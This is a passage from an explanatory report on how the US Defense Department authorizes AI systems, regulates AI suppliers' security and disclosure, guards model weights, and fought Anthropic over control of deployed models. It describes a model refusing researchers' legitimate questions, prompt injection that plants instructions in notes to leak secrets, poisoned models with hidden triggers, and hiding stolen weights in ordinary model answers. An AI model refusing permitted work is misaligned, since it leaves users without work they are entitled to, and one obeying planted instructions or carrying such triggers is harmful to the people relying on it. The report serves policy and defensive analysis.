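The guide relieves authorizing officials of responsibility for performance, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. They know how to judge networks and intrusions, but few could say whether 90% recall is good enough for finding launchers. They still cannot ignore performance, because a sudden fall in recall may be the first sign of poisoned data. The guide does not specify how poor performance must be before an official should refuse authorization.

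The guide also says that there is no single standard yet for how much evidence is enough. Each DoD organization sets its own tolerance for risk, so the Navy could refuse a model that the Army accepts on the same evidence. If steps or evidence are missing, the official can grant only a limited authorization, called an ATO with conditions, and the gaps go into the plan of action and milestones.

### Adding a model to an authorized system

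Suppose the sorter has been running for a year under an ATO. The Army now wants to add a language model that reads the analysts' notes on flagged pictures and writes a daily summary for the commander.

The cybersecurity team first works out which security requirements apply to the summariser and assesses it. Under the Department of Defense guide, the evidence should include:

- who supplied the model and how they trained it;
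- the results of vulnerability scans and security tests;
- a list of its software components;
- purchase documents and records of changes.

The team then judges whether the model would bring unacceptable risk to the system. The authorizing official makes the final decision on whether adding the model requires a new authorization. Under the guide, that depends on whether the system's "risk posture" has changed, a term the guide does not define. If the summariser runs on the same servers, reads only notes already stored there and shows its summaries to the same people, the official could reasonably let the existing ATO stand.

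The answer should probably be different if the summariser also sends its summaries to a headquarters on another network. The two systems would then need an interconnection agreement that sets out what passes between them. One purpose of the agreement is to stop network defenders from mistaking the AI system's activity for an intruder's. An attacker could also use prompt injection to send secrets out over the connection, for example by planting instructions in a document that an analyst copies into the notes. The official would have good reason to require a new authorization and to check whether the summaries need a higher confidentiality rating than the notes.

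Suppose the scan finds a critical flaw in the software that loads the summariser, and nobody can fix it before the planned start date. As with the flaw in the sorter's image software, the official can refuse, or go ahead and justify the decision in the plan of action and milestones. Refusing would do the Army little harm here, since the sorter can carry on without the summariser. The guide itself sets no limit on how long such a flaw may stay open, so the dates in the plan matter a great deal.

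Responsibility for performance is harder to assign. If the drones photograph 100 launchers in a month, the sorter finds 90 of them and the summariser mentions 90% of those, the commander learns of about 81. Each model could meet a 90% requirement while the two together fall well short of it.

The sorter's testers and the summariser's supplier each measured only their own model. The authorizing official may have both figures in the file but is not responsible for either. DoD's manual on operational testing leaves out models like the summariser, and the CDAO's toolkit is only advice. Even if everyone followed the guide, the commander could still be unaware that one launcher in five is missing from the summary. The Army can avoid this by having somebody test the two models together and naming the person who accepts the result.

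### Monitoring and permission to go without it

Binding instructions require security monitoring once the system is in use. The Department of Defense guide recommends watching for intruders, departures from the model's trained behaviour, and floods of junk data meant to distort its outputs. For example, an enemy might put out hundreds of cheap decoys so that false launchers fill the top of the sorter's queue. Attackers can also send queries that make monitoring expensive.

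A model that keeps learning in the field needs closer attention because it gradually stops being the model that DoD assessed. The guide treats when to stop the learning as an operational risk decision. It also recommends setting the conditions for retraining before the system goes into use.

Authorizing officials may in some cases accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but they must document and justify the decision in a plan of action and milestones and in an "exception to policy", a formal waiver. This can be sensible if, for example, a drone flies under radio silence and cannot send back logs, or a small processor has no spare capacity to record its own activity. But the waiver can also remove the means of noticing that the model has begun to fail. An official who is not responsible for the model's performance can therefore decide not to collect evidence about it, and the guide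 does not require that official to consult the testers first.

### Continuous authorization and borrowed evidence

An ordinary authorization runs for a set period, after which the official has to decide again. Under a continuous authorization, the system keeps its approval as long as its owners can show through constant monitoring that the risk is still acceptable. According to the Department of Defense guide, a 2022 DoD memorandum requires three competencies for continuous authorization, including continuous monitoring and active cyber defence, the ability to respond to attacks as they happen. When the second version of the guide came out, the CIO and the CDAO had not yet set criteria for AI systems.

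Those criteria will be hard to write for models that suppliers often retrain. A security scan cannot show that the sorter's winter version still finds launchers in the desert, so an automated check would also have to run the model on pictures its developers have not seen. Developers who get a weekly score on the same pictures will gradually tune the model to them. DoD would therefore need a steady supply of new test pictures.

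Reciprocity means that one office accepts another's security evidence instead of repeating the work. Suppose the Navy wants to use the Army's sorter on ships. It can probably reuse the scan results and the supplier's records, but it can learn very little about launchers on a coast from the Army's figures for launchers in the desert. The guide therefore requires a review of whether the evidence meets the needs of the new use.

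The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, pushes officials harder towards reuse. It requires DoD's software platforms to share evidence in a standard machine-readable form, which authorizing officials "will accept" to grant reciprocity. The rule should save months of repeated scanning, but it could spread one office's mistake to every office that relies on the evidence. The shared evidence has to identify remaining weaknesses, which gives the receiving official something to check. The Navy would still have to test the sorter over water.

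Reuse also complicates disposal. When a model is retired, the guide requires DoD to account for its weights, data, software packages and web applications, following National Security Agency destruction procedures. If the Navy has adapted its own copy of the sorter, the weights will still exist after the Army destroys everything it holds.

### Which parts bind

Readers can tell the Department of Defense guide's binding requirements from its advice most quickly by looking for the rule a sentence cites. The table sorts the guide's main steps this way.

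| Step | What DoD organisations must do | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Security needs | Rate the system under the rules for national security systems | Whether to review the rating before the next re-authorization |
| Controls | Choose controls from the national security catalogue | Which of the guide's AI controls to apply |
| Development | Train models on authorized infrastructure | Whether to isolate the training network |
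| Authorization | Hold a current authorization, put the model's assessment in the file and justify serious unfixed flaws | How much evidence is enough |
| Monitoring | Monitor security, review controls at least yearly and document any waiver | How often to check performance, and when to withdraw a model |
| Disposal | Destroy or wipe storage by approved methods | How to trace copies in other offices |

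The right-hand column contains most of the AI-specific judgements. The binding rules mostly predate the guide and apply to any DoD computer system, so an organisation could follow all of them and still know little about how its model behaves.

### AI tools that write military software

Under Department of War Instruction 8430.01, in force since September 2026, any AI tools that DoD organisations use to develop proprietary software must be "developed with AI cybersecurity requirements as defined in" the guide. The tools also need formal cybersecurity approval, and designated authorities must be able to audit their use.

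The instruction does not specify which of the guide's requirements a tool must meet, which is a problem because the guide lets each organisation choose the controls that suit it. A commercial supplier may also have trained its coding model before DoD asked for such controls. Whoever approves the tool will have to decide which parts of the guide apply and whether the supplier's existing practices satisfy them.

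The Pentagon's instruction leaves accountability for AI-generated code with "developers and development teams". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to suggest that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly. But the instruction does not require a team to name one person who is accountable for a given piece of code.

A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. Other AI-generated code needs the same review and testing as handwritten code, or similar, but the instruction does not require a person to approve each change. Someone therefore has to correctly identify the critical changes. A team might accept a new routine for shrinking drone pictures on automated checks alone because it looks harmless, even though it makes the sorter miss launchers.

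One paragraph of the instruction requires DoD organisations to take several steps for "each AI-enabled capability". They must assess the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor the benchmarks continuously during operation. These requirements appear to apply well beyond coding tools, because the paragraph's wording is broad and the instruction as a whole covers nearly all DoD software outside early research and prototyping. However, the paragraph is under the heading "AI in Software Development", so an office could argue that it covers only tools for programmers.

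On the broader reading, the Army would have to set a benchmark for the summariser and keep measuring the summariser against it. This would close much of the gap that the guide leaves on performance. Some of the gap would remain, because the duty applies to the organisation as a whole and the instruction does not say which official must judge the results satisfactory. The Army could also set separate benchmarks for the sorter and the summariser and never measure the output that reaches the commander.

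### The new framework and the old instruction

The tailoring guide is based on the Risk Management Framework. On 24 September 2025, ten weeks after the guide's second version, the Department of Defense announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Officials had spent months vowing to "blow up" the framework, MeriTalk reported. The Department of War press release called the framework "previous" and criticised its static checklists and manual processes.

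The construct's five phases are:

- design, when engineers build security into the plans;
- build, when they carry out the plans and the system reaches its first working form;
- test, with thorough checks and stress tests before full use;
- onboard, when automated monitoring starts as the system goes into service;
- operations, with live dashboards and alerts.

It also has ten principles, among them automation, continuous monitoring, training and reciprocity. Several of these already appear in the guide, so much of the construct is a change of emphasis. Onboarding may be a more practical change. According to a Department of Defense chart, a cybersecurity service provider, an organisation that helps defend DoD's networks, reviews the risk and checks the most important controls. It then connects the system either fully or partially. A partial connection comes with isolation, new sensors and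 a further review. If the sorter were only partially connected, it could have an ATO and still reach only some of the analysts who need it.

The announcement gave little detail. *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and cybersecurity professionals, described a two-page outline and a graphic. A government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and funding. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, welcomed the direction but asked whether this was "just a name change", since the old framework had lacked enforcement and support from leaders. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert said that leaders always promise an end to checklists, but that requiring people to prove they have met controls tends to produce new checklists.

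Despite the word "previous", the framework's binding instruction, Instruction 8510.01, seems to be in force. The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (November 2025) from CSIAC, a DoD information centre, still lists it, and CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* records no replacement up to 3 August 2026. This evidence is indirect, but a programme manager who stopped following the instruction because of a press release would be taking a serious risk.

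The guide has probably not changed either. Department of War Instruction 8430.01 cites the edition of 14 July 2025, which suggests that version 2 was still current in September 2026. The instruction's references include neither Instruction 8510.01 nor the construct, and its text refers simply to "risk management processes". Cybersecurity staff therefore have to work out for themselves how a guide written for the old framework fits the five new phases.

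## Security and disclosure duties for AI suppliers

The tailoring guide covers AI systems that DoD runs or that a contractor runs for it. But a company that sells DoD a commercial language model usually trained it on its own servers, for its own customers, before it signed any military contract. A spy could copy or alter the model there without accessing a DoD network. Congress tried to address this risk in section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA.

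### What section 1513 requires

The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that DoD acquires, and then require suppliers to follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover:

- risks to and from DoD's workforce, including insiders who abuse their access;
- training in AI security;
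- supply chains, including counterfeit parts and poisoned data;
- tampering by adversaries;
- accidental exposure or theft of systems and data;
- governance, continuous monitoring and incident reporting;
- commercial products for monitoring AI systems.

The reference to DoD's own workforce is odd in a law about suppliers, since the people best placed to steal a commercial model work for the company that built it. The Secretary can still cover that company's employees, because the framework must address "all relevant aspects" of security.

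The law covers the finished model as well as its source code, weights, training data, details of the training methods and the software that evaluates whether the system is trustworthy. For the Army's image sorter, that would include the labelled drone pictures and the program that calculates its recall. An enemy who altered that program could make a bad sorter pass its tests without changing the sorter.

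The framework must require protection proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do, and give priority to the most capable AI systems. For these, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar" to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. A frontier AI company that wanted DoD's business might therefore have to guard its weights roughly as the government guards an intelligence network, even if nearly all its customers were civilians.

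AGORA's text also requires the Secretary, when turning the framework into rules, to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment. If a rule required two people to approve every use of the model weights, the company could count the hours its researchers lost, but nobody could say with much confidence how likely a theft had been or how much damage it would have done. Such a comparison can easily put too much emphasis on the effect that is easier to measure, and the law does not specify how to correct for that.

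### How the duties would reach a company

The Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), DoD's addition to the government's contracting rules, or "take other similar action". A security standard in the DFARS can become a standard clause that suppliers accept when they sign a contract. The duty applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with DoD, so it can cover a cloud provider as well as the developer. A small firm that labels pictures for the sorter's supplier has no agreement with DoD, so the requirements would apply to it only if the new clause obliged the supplier to pass them on.

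As far as feasible, the framework must also extend DoD's existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether contractors protect the government's information on their own networks. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) explains that a company's level depends on the information it handles. Level 1 applies to non-public information from a government contract and requires basic safeguards, such as restricting access to authorized users. Level 2 applies to controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but unclassified material such as technical drawings, and requires the 110 security controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171. Level 3 adds an assessment by DoD.

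CMMC bases protection on the sensitivity of government information, which makes it an awkward base for AI security. If a company trained a model with its own money and data, the weights may not count as government information. The company could then pass a CMMC assessment of the network that holds its DoD contract files while keeping its weights on another network that nobody had assessed. To extend CMMC to AI, DoD would have to make the model's value a reason for protection, alongside the sensitivity of government information.

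### A framework built on a suspended scheme

DoD was introducing CMMC in phases. From 10 November 2025, contractors had to assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2. Phase 2 would have required outside certification at Level 2 for many contracts from 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that DoD suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, arguing that the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

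Suppliers must still protect DoD's information, and DoD still carries out some assessments itself. But during the suspension, programme managers may not require a CMMC assessment by an outside firm or a Level 3 assessment. Section 1513 calls for the strongest protection around the most capable models, but DoD has suspended the independent checks that might have confirmed that protection was in place.

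Self-assessment carries some legal risk. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, on 3 November 2026. The government alleged that they had claimed payment while knowing that they did not meet the security requirements in their contracts, but it did not allege a security breach. The claims went back to January 2018, so the penalty came years too late to prevent any theft that the alleged failures might have allowed.

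A task force reviewing CMMC includes offices for acquisition, intelligence and security, the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to a list that Davies, the CIO, gave in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The list did not include the CDAO, although Congress wants the AI framework to build on whatever parts of CMMC the task force keeps. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that DoD had received over 1,100 responses from industry by September, and that more than half supported the pause. Davies said the scheme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time, which would suit models that suppliers keep retraining. The task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*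 (2026), but Phase 2 was still on hold in mid-November.

DoD does not appear to have published the AI framework by early December 2026. Section 1513 sets no deadline for it and requires only a status update to Congress, due on 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that this date had passed, but it is unclear whether Congress received the update. Contract rules could take much longer. Congress started CMMC with a provision in the FY2020 NDAA, and the Crowell & Moring law firm's analysis *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that the program took years to come into effect. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House's version of that bill would create a team to deal with a backlog of DFARS work.

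A programme office worried about model weights does not have to wait for all this. The July instructions still allow programme managers to "require additional cybersecurity protections" in line with existing law (National Law Review, *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, 2026). The Army could write a rule on access to the weights into the sorter's next contract.

### Why weights need more protection than documents

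The 110 controls are mostly meant to keep sensitive information from unauthorized readers. A company can leave a drawing of a missile launcher encrypted until an engineer needs it, but the weights of a model in constant use are ordinarily held decrypted in the memory of many chips. Researchers, engineers and automated programs also need to work with the weights, and a thief could steal them through any of these users.

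Stolen model weights are also a larger loss than a stolen drawing, which reveals only one design. The thief gets everything the model can do, and the owner cannot cut off access. The thief can retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses requests or, as with an imitation trained on the model's outputs, practise attacks on it in private.

The one security advantage of weights is that they are large and so take longer to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company capped outgoing traffic from those servers at one megabyte a second, the copy would take more than 11 days, and a thief detected after 24 hours would have less than 9% of the model. The same cap would not protect a one-megabyte document, which a thief could copy in a second.

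The standard early work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They described 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals who attack many targets opportunistically;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state cyber agencies;
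5. those agencies' top-priority operations.

Their advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and using hardware that keeps them encrypted even while the model runs. The levels are useful because they specify which attackers a system should withstand, and "secure" is vague without that. Section 1513 instead uses national security systems as its point of comparison, so DoD would still have to decide whether its strictest tier should withstand level 4 or level 5 attackers.

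Since then, companies and researchers have worked on making it harder to move stolen weights out of a company's systems. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its model weights. A patient attacker might get around such a limit by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, which the company has to send to users. In November 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed checking answers against what the model should have produced. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check would have slowed this kind of theft by a factor of more than 200.

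None of these measures prevents distillation, the form of model extraction that builds an imitation from a model's answers, because the attacker does not need to take the weights. A House bill of October 2026 would have NIST and industry define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

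### A bill on what suppliers must report

Even a well-guarded company may have its model weights stolen, and DoD would then need to know quickly. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill's notification system grew out of Gillibrand's June bill on military AI. S. 5601 was still a proposal before the Senate Armed Services Committee in the latest reports, from October.

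Banks set out the reasons in a letter to the Pentagon that month. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that a malicious employee could reveal military applications, steal model weights or plant a backdoor, and cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. The letter contained no new case of espionage at DoD's AI suppliers. His argument from a known risk is reasonable, but it does not establish how often such thefts happen.

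The bill would cover a company that has or seeks AI contracts with DoD worth at least $100 million in total. Two contracts of $60 million each would meet this threshold. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The image sorter's supplier, with one contract of $5 million, would not have to report to DoD under the bill, however valuable its weights were to an enemy.

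Covered companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can reach the weights, and any known or suspected material incident, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took "concerning" actions unprompted, so the bill reaches failures that involve no attacker. Several time limits would apply:

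- 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights;
- seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour, counted from when the company discovers that it is material;
- at most 90 days between certifications that everything submitted is still accurate and complete.

Suppose the bill is law and DoD has issued the regulations, which would be due 180 days after enactment. An alarm goes off at a covered supplier on Monday morning, 30 days after the supplier last certified its information.

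| When | What happens | What the bill would require |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | An engineer's account has sent a huge file from a server that holds the weights | On a strict reading, the 72 hours start |
| Monday, 15:00 | Investigators conclude that the file probably contained the weights | On a looser reading, the 72 hours start here |
| Thursday, 09:00 | The company notifies DoD | The strict deadline for the theft |
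| Friday, 12:00 | The company finds a jailbreak that a thief could also find, and judges it material | The seven days for the jailbreak start |
| Second Thursday, 09:00 | The Secretary informs the House and Senate Armed Services Committees | Seven days after DoD received the notice |
| Second Friday, 12:00 | The company reports the jailbreak | The deadline for the vulnerability |
| Day 60 | The company certifies its updated information | 90 days after the last certification |

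The six-hour gap between the two readings matters little here, but in a real investigation it could be six weeks. A company with only a suspicion might argue that it had not yet discovered a theft and could wait for the next certification. The regulations could prevent this by counting the disclosure deadline from when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has taken the weights.

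Notice after 72 hours would let DoD watch for attacks that the thief had practised on the stolen copy, or withdraw the model from its most sensitive work, but it could not recover the weights. How DoD handled the report internally would depend on its incident procedures, which members of the House also want to strengthen.

House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a gentler proposal from Representative Jackson of Texas, would have DoD issue voluntary guidance to suppliers on insider threats. Another amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would ban contracts for goods or services that use AI unless the supplier first provides a bill of materials for the AI, and would require the supplier to be able to deliver an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The second amendment would restore much of what Congress left out of section 1512. It is unclear whether the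 House adopted either amendment.

### The documents DoD can already request

DoD has moved faster on disclosure under the Trump administration's "unbiased AI" policy, which applies to language models. In October 2026 it issued contract guidance to carry out the policy. MeriTalk reports that suppliers may have to provide documentation of the model or system, their acceptable use policies, resources for users and a way to report outputs that seem to break the "unbiased AI" policy. For riskier uses, contracting officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. The duties extend to subcontractors that provide the AI.

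If DoD notifies a supplier in writing that an output appears to violate the contract, the supplier has 15 business days to respond, though the response might not correct the problem. DoD's offices may adapt the model clauses to each purchase, but the terms are meant to be material, which gives DoD grounds to act if a supplier fails to take the required corrective action.

The documents could also help with security. For example, a supplier's account of how it trained a summariser would help testers decide where to look for poisoned data. But the policy's purpose does not require officials to pass the documents to the cybersecurity team, so a programme manager should arrange this when writing the contract.

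### Cost, duplication and secrecy

Small firms object most to the cost. The head of SmartCert, a five-person company, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, or nearly $40,000 per person. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses blamed much of the expense on officials who mark information as CUI unnecessarily. The Small Business Administration has cited costs approaching $600,000 for individual firms, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

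Few witnesses wanted weaker protection for information that matters. SmartCert's head, Lyndon Lattie, asked DoD to "aim the bar" at such information, and the task force concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's outside assessors and so has an interest in their survival, supports cutting unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork. Section 1513's requirements must already fit the task each company performs, so a firm that labels unclassified pictures would not need the defences of one that hosts frontier weights.

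A supplier's size is a poor guide to risk, however. A company of 20 people might hold the weights of a model that finds missile launchers. If DoD exempts small suppliers to save them money, those weights will be less protected. For a few of these suppliers, it may be better for DoD to pay for the security or host the model itself.

Larger companies have more reason to complain about duplication. Holland & Knight notes that a DFARS clause already requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. S. 5601 would add another 72-hour report. A House bill would require developers of the most capable models to report a theft of weights to the Department of Commerce within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A company could therefore have to file three reports about one theft while still trying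 to stop it.

The rules would not fully overlap, because the DFARS clause was developed around defence information and may not cover a company's commercial weights. That gap justifies a new reporting duty, but hardly three separate forms. Congress could let one report satisfy all three requirements and have the agencies share it.

Keeping this information secret is a harder problem. DoD would hold an account, updated every 90 days, of how each of its largest AI suppliers guards its weights and who can access them. A spy who obtained it would learn about the defenses of all these suppliers at once. The House bill includes protections for sensitive and classified information, and S. 5601's regulations would need equally strong ones. DoD could reduce the risk further by leaving the most detailed records with each supplier and sending inspectors to read them there.

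## Control over a supplied model after deployment

Even if a supplier keeps its model's weights fully secure, the armed forces that rely on the model may worry that the supplier could restrict how they use it, change it or switch it off. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued over this kind of control in public and in two courts.

A supplier can control a model after deployment by forbidding certain uses in its contract, training the model to refuse certain requests or, if it has remote access, altering the model or shutting it down. The dispute began over contract terms, but the government defended its actions largely with arguments about remote access and training.

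### The dispute with Anthropic

DoD had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. DoD does not seem to have objected to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

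That autumn DoD asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company wanted "veto power" over military operations, and that this power belonged to the President and the officials under him.

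The main events of 2026 were:

- 24 February: Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise DoD would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for DoD and some others to phase it out. Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
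- 3 March: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Within days the CIO told DoD's offices to remove its products within 180 days.
- 26 March: the California court suspended the President's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations.
- 27 August: the same court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September: a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

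The two threats of 24 February are hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. DoD had called the risk unacceptable but needed up to 180 days to remove the model, which suggests that a force can come to depend deeply on one supplier.

### What the two courts decided

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The evidence in court did not support this. Once Claude is running on DoD's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its contract terms.

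The government then argued that Anthropic might poison the next version, which is a more serious worry. DoD and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, but a model with a hidden trigger could pass, like the sorter that ignores striped launchers. However, the same worry applies to any supplier of such models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

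The California court found that the distrust came largely from Anthropic's public criticism, and that punishing the company for this criticism violated the First Amendment. It also held that the statute in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. DoD had also broken its own procedure, because the required risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

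The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the D.C. Circuit held that this law requires no bad motive. In the majority's words, what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude through training, and thought DoD could reasonably fear that it would build in more. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim about control after deployment.

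According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also had before it two incidents in which Claude refused researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California court gave what appear to be the same incidents much less weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had asked about the use of Claude in the operation, and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

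The refusals show a danger, since a model's training can make it turn down legitimate work and the user may have no way to overrule it. DoD can look for refusals before it approves a model, provided it tests the version that the forces will use, but a hidden trigger is much harder to find.

### Where the dispute stands

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, DoD may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department, but the rest of the government may still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the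 court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (remarks reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Asked whether DoD uses Claude, Michael answered "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses. Michael also said that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits go well beyond the two restrictions in the California record, and it is unclear whether the terms have changed or Michael was reading them broadly.

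DoD has meanwhile found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The fact sheet does not name the companies or give the terms. Hegseth's January order calls for "any lawful use" language in every DoD contract for AI services, but it is unclear whether any of the eight companies negotiated limits of its own.

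Nobody showed in the California case that Anthropic had ever switched off a model the government was using, but government agencies did cut off their own access. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the President's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Soldiers who lose a model in the middle of a task are no better off if their own department, rather than the supplier, cut off access.

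### The President's memorandum

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were under way, the President signed NSPM-11. It applies to DoD, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work, and it has four pillars:

- *adoption*: make the most advanced models widely available "without delay";
- *adaptation*: adjust commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build it internally where commercial products will not do;
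- *assurance*: make sure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that they operate within law and policy;
- *accountability*: keep AI from being a tool of censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The White House memorandum defines the four qualities under assurance. *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including some the system was not meant for. The Army's image sorter is reliable in the desert if it finds launchers there day after day, and robust if it still finds them in snow. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action.

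None of the definitions includes a minimum score or specifies who must have these abilities. The second omission matters for a commercial model because the supplier can steer it by retraining it, while DoD may be able only to adjust its instructions and filters or stop using it.

The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

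It is unclear how much the wording on approval covers. Read strictly, it applies only to modifications, so a supplier could never hold an off switch, even one it may use only with permission. In the White House fact sheet, disabling and degrading also require approval, and the approval must come in advance. A programme manager who wants the supplier to keep an emergency off switch should settle this before signing.

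The clause is also aimed at what a supplier is able to do, which a contract mostly does not control. If the summariser runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can switch it off even if it has promised not to. DoD can remove that power by running the model itself, but it then has to guard another copy of the weights, and the usual advice is to keep few copies.

The clause would probably not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic had no remote access for DoD to take away. The government might argue that a contract term lets a supplier "prevent use" of a model, but a supplier that cannot see or block a use can only object to it afterwards. The demand for "any lawful use" addresses such terms more directly.

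### Ending a contract, and who answers

NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can end the contract for default, because the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, because the government no longer wants the product.

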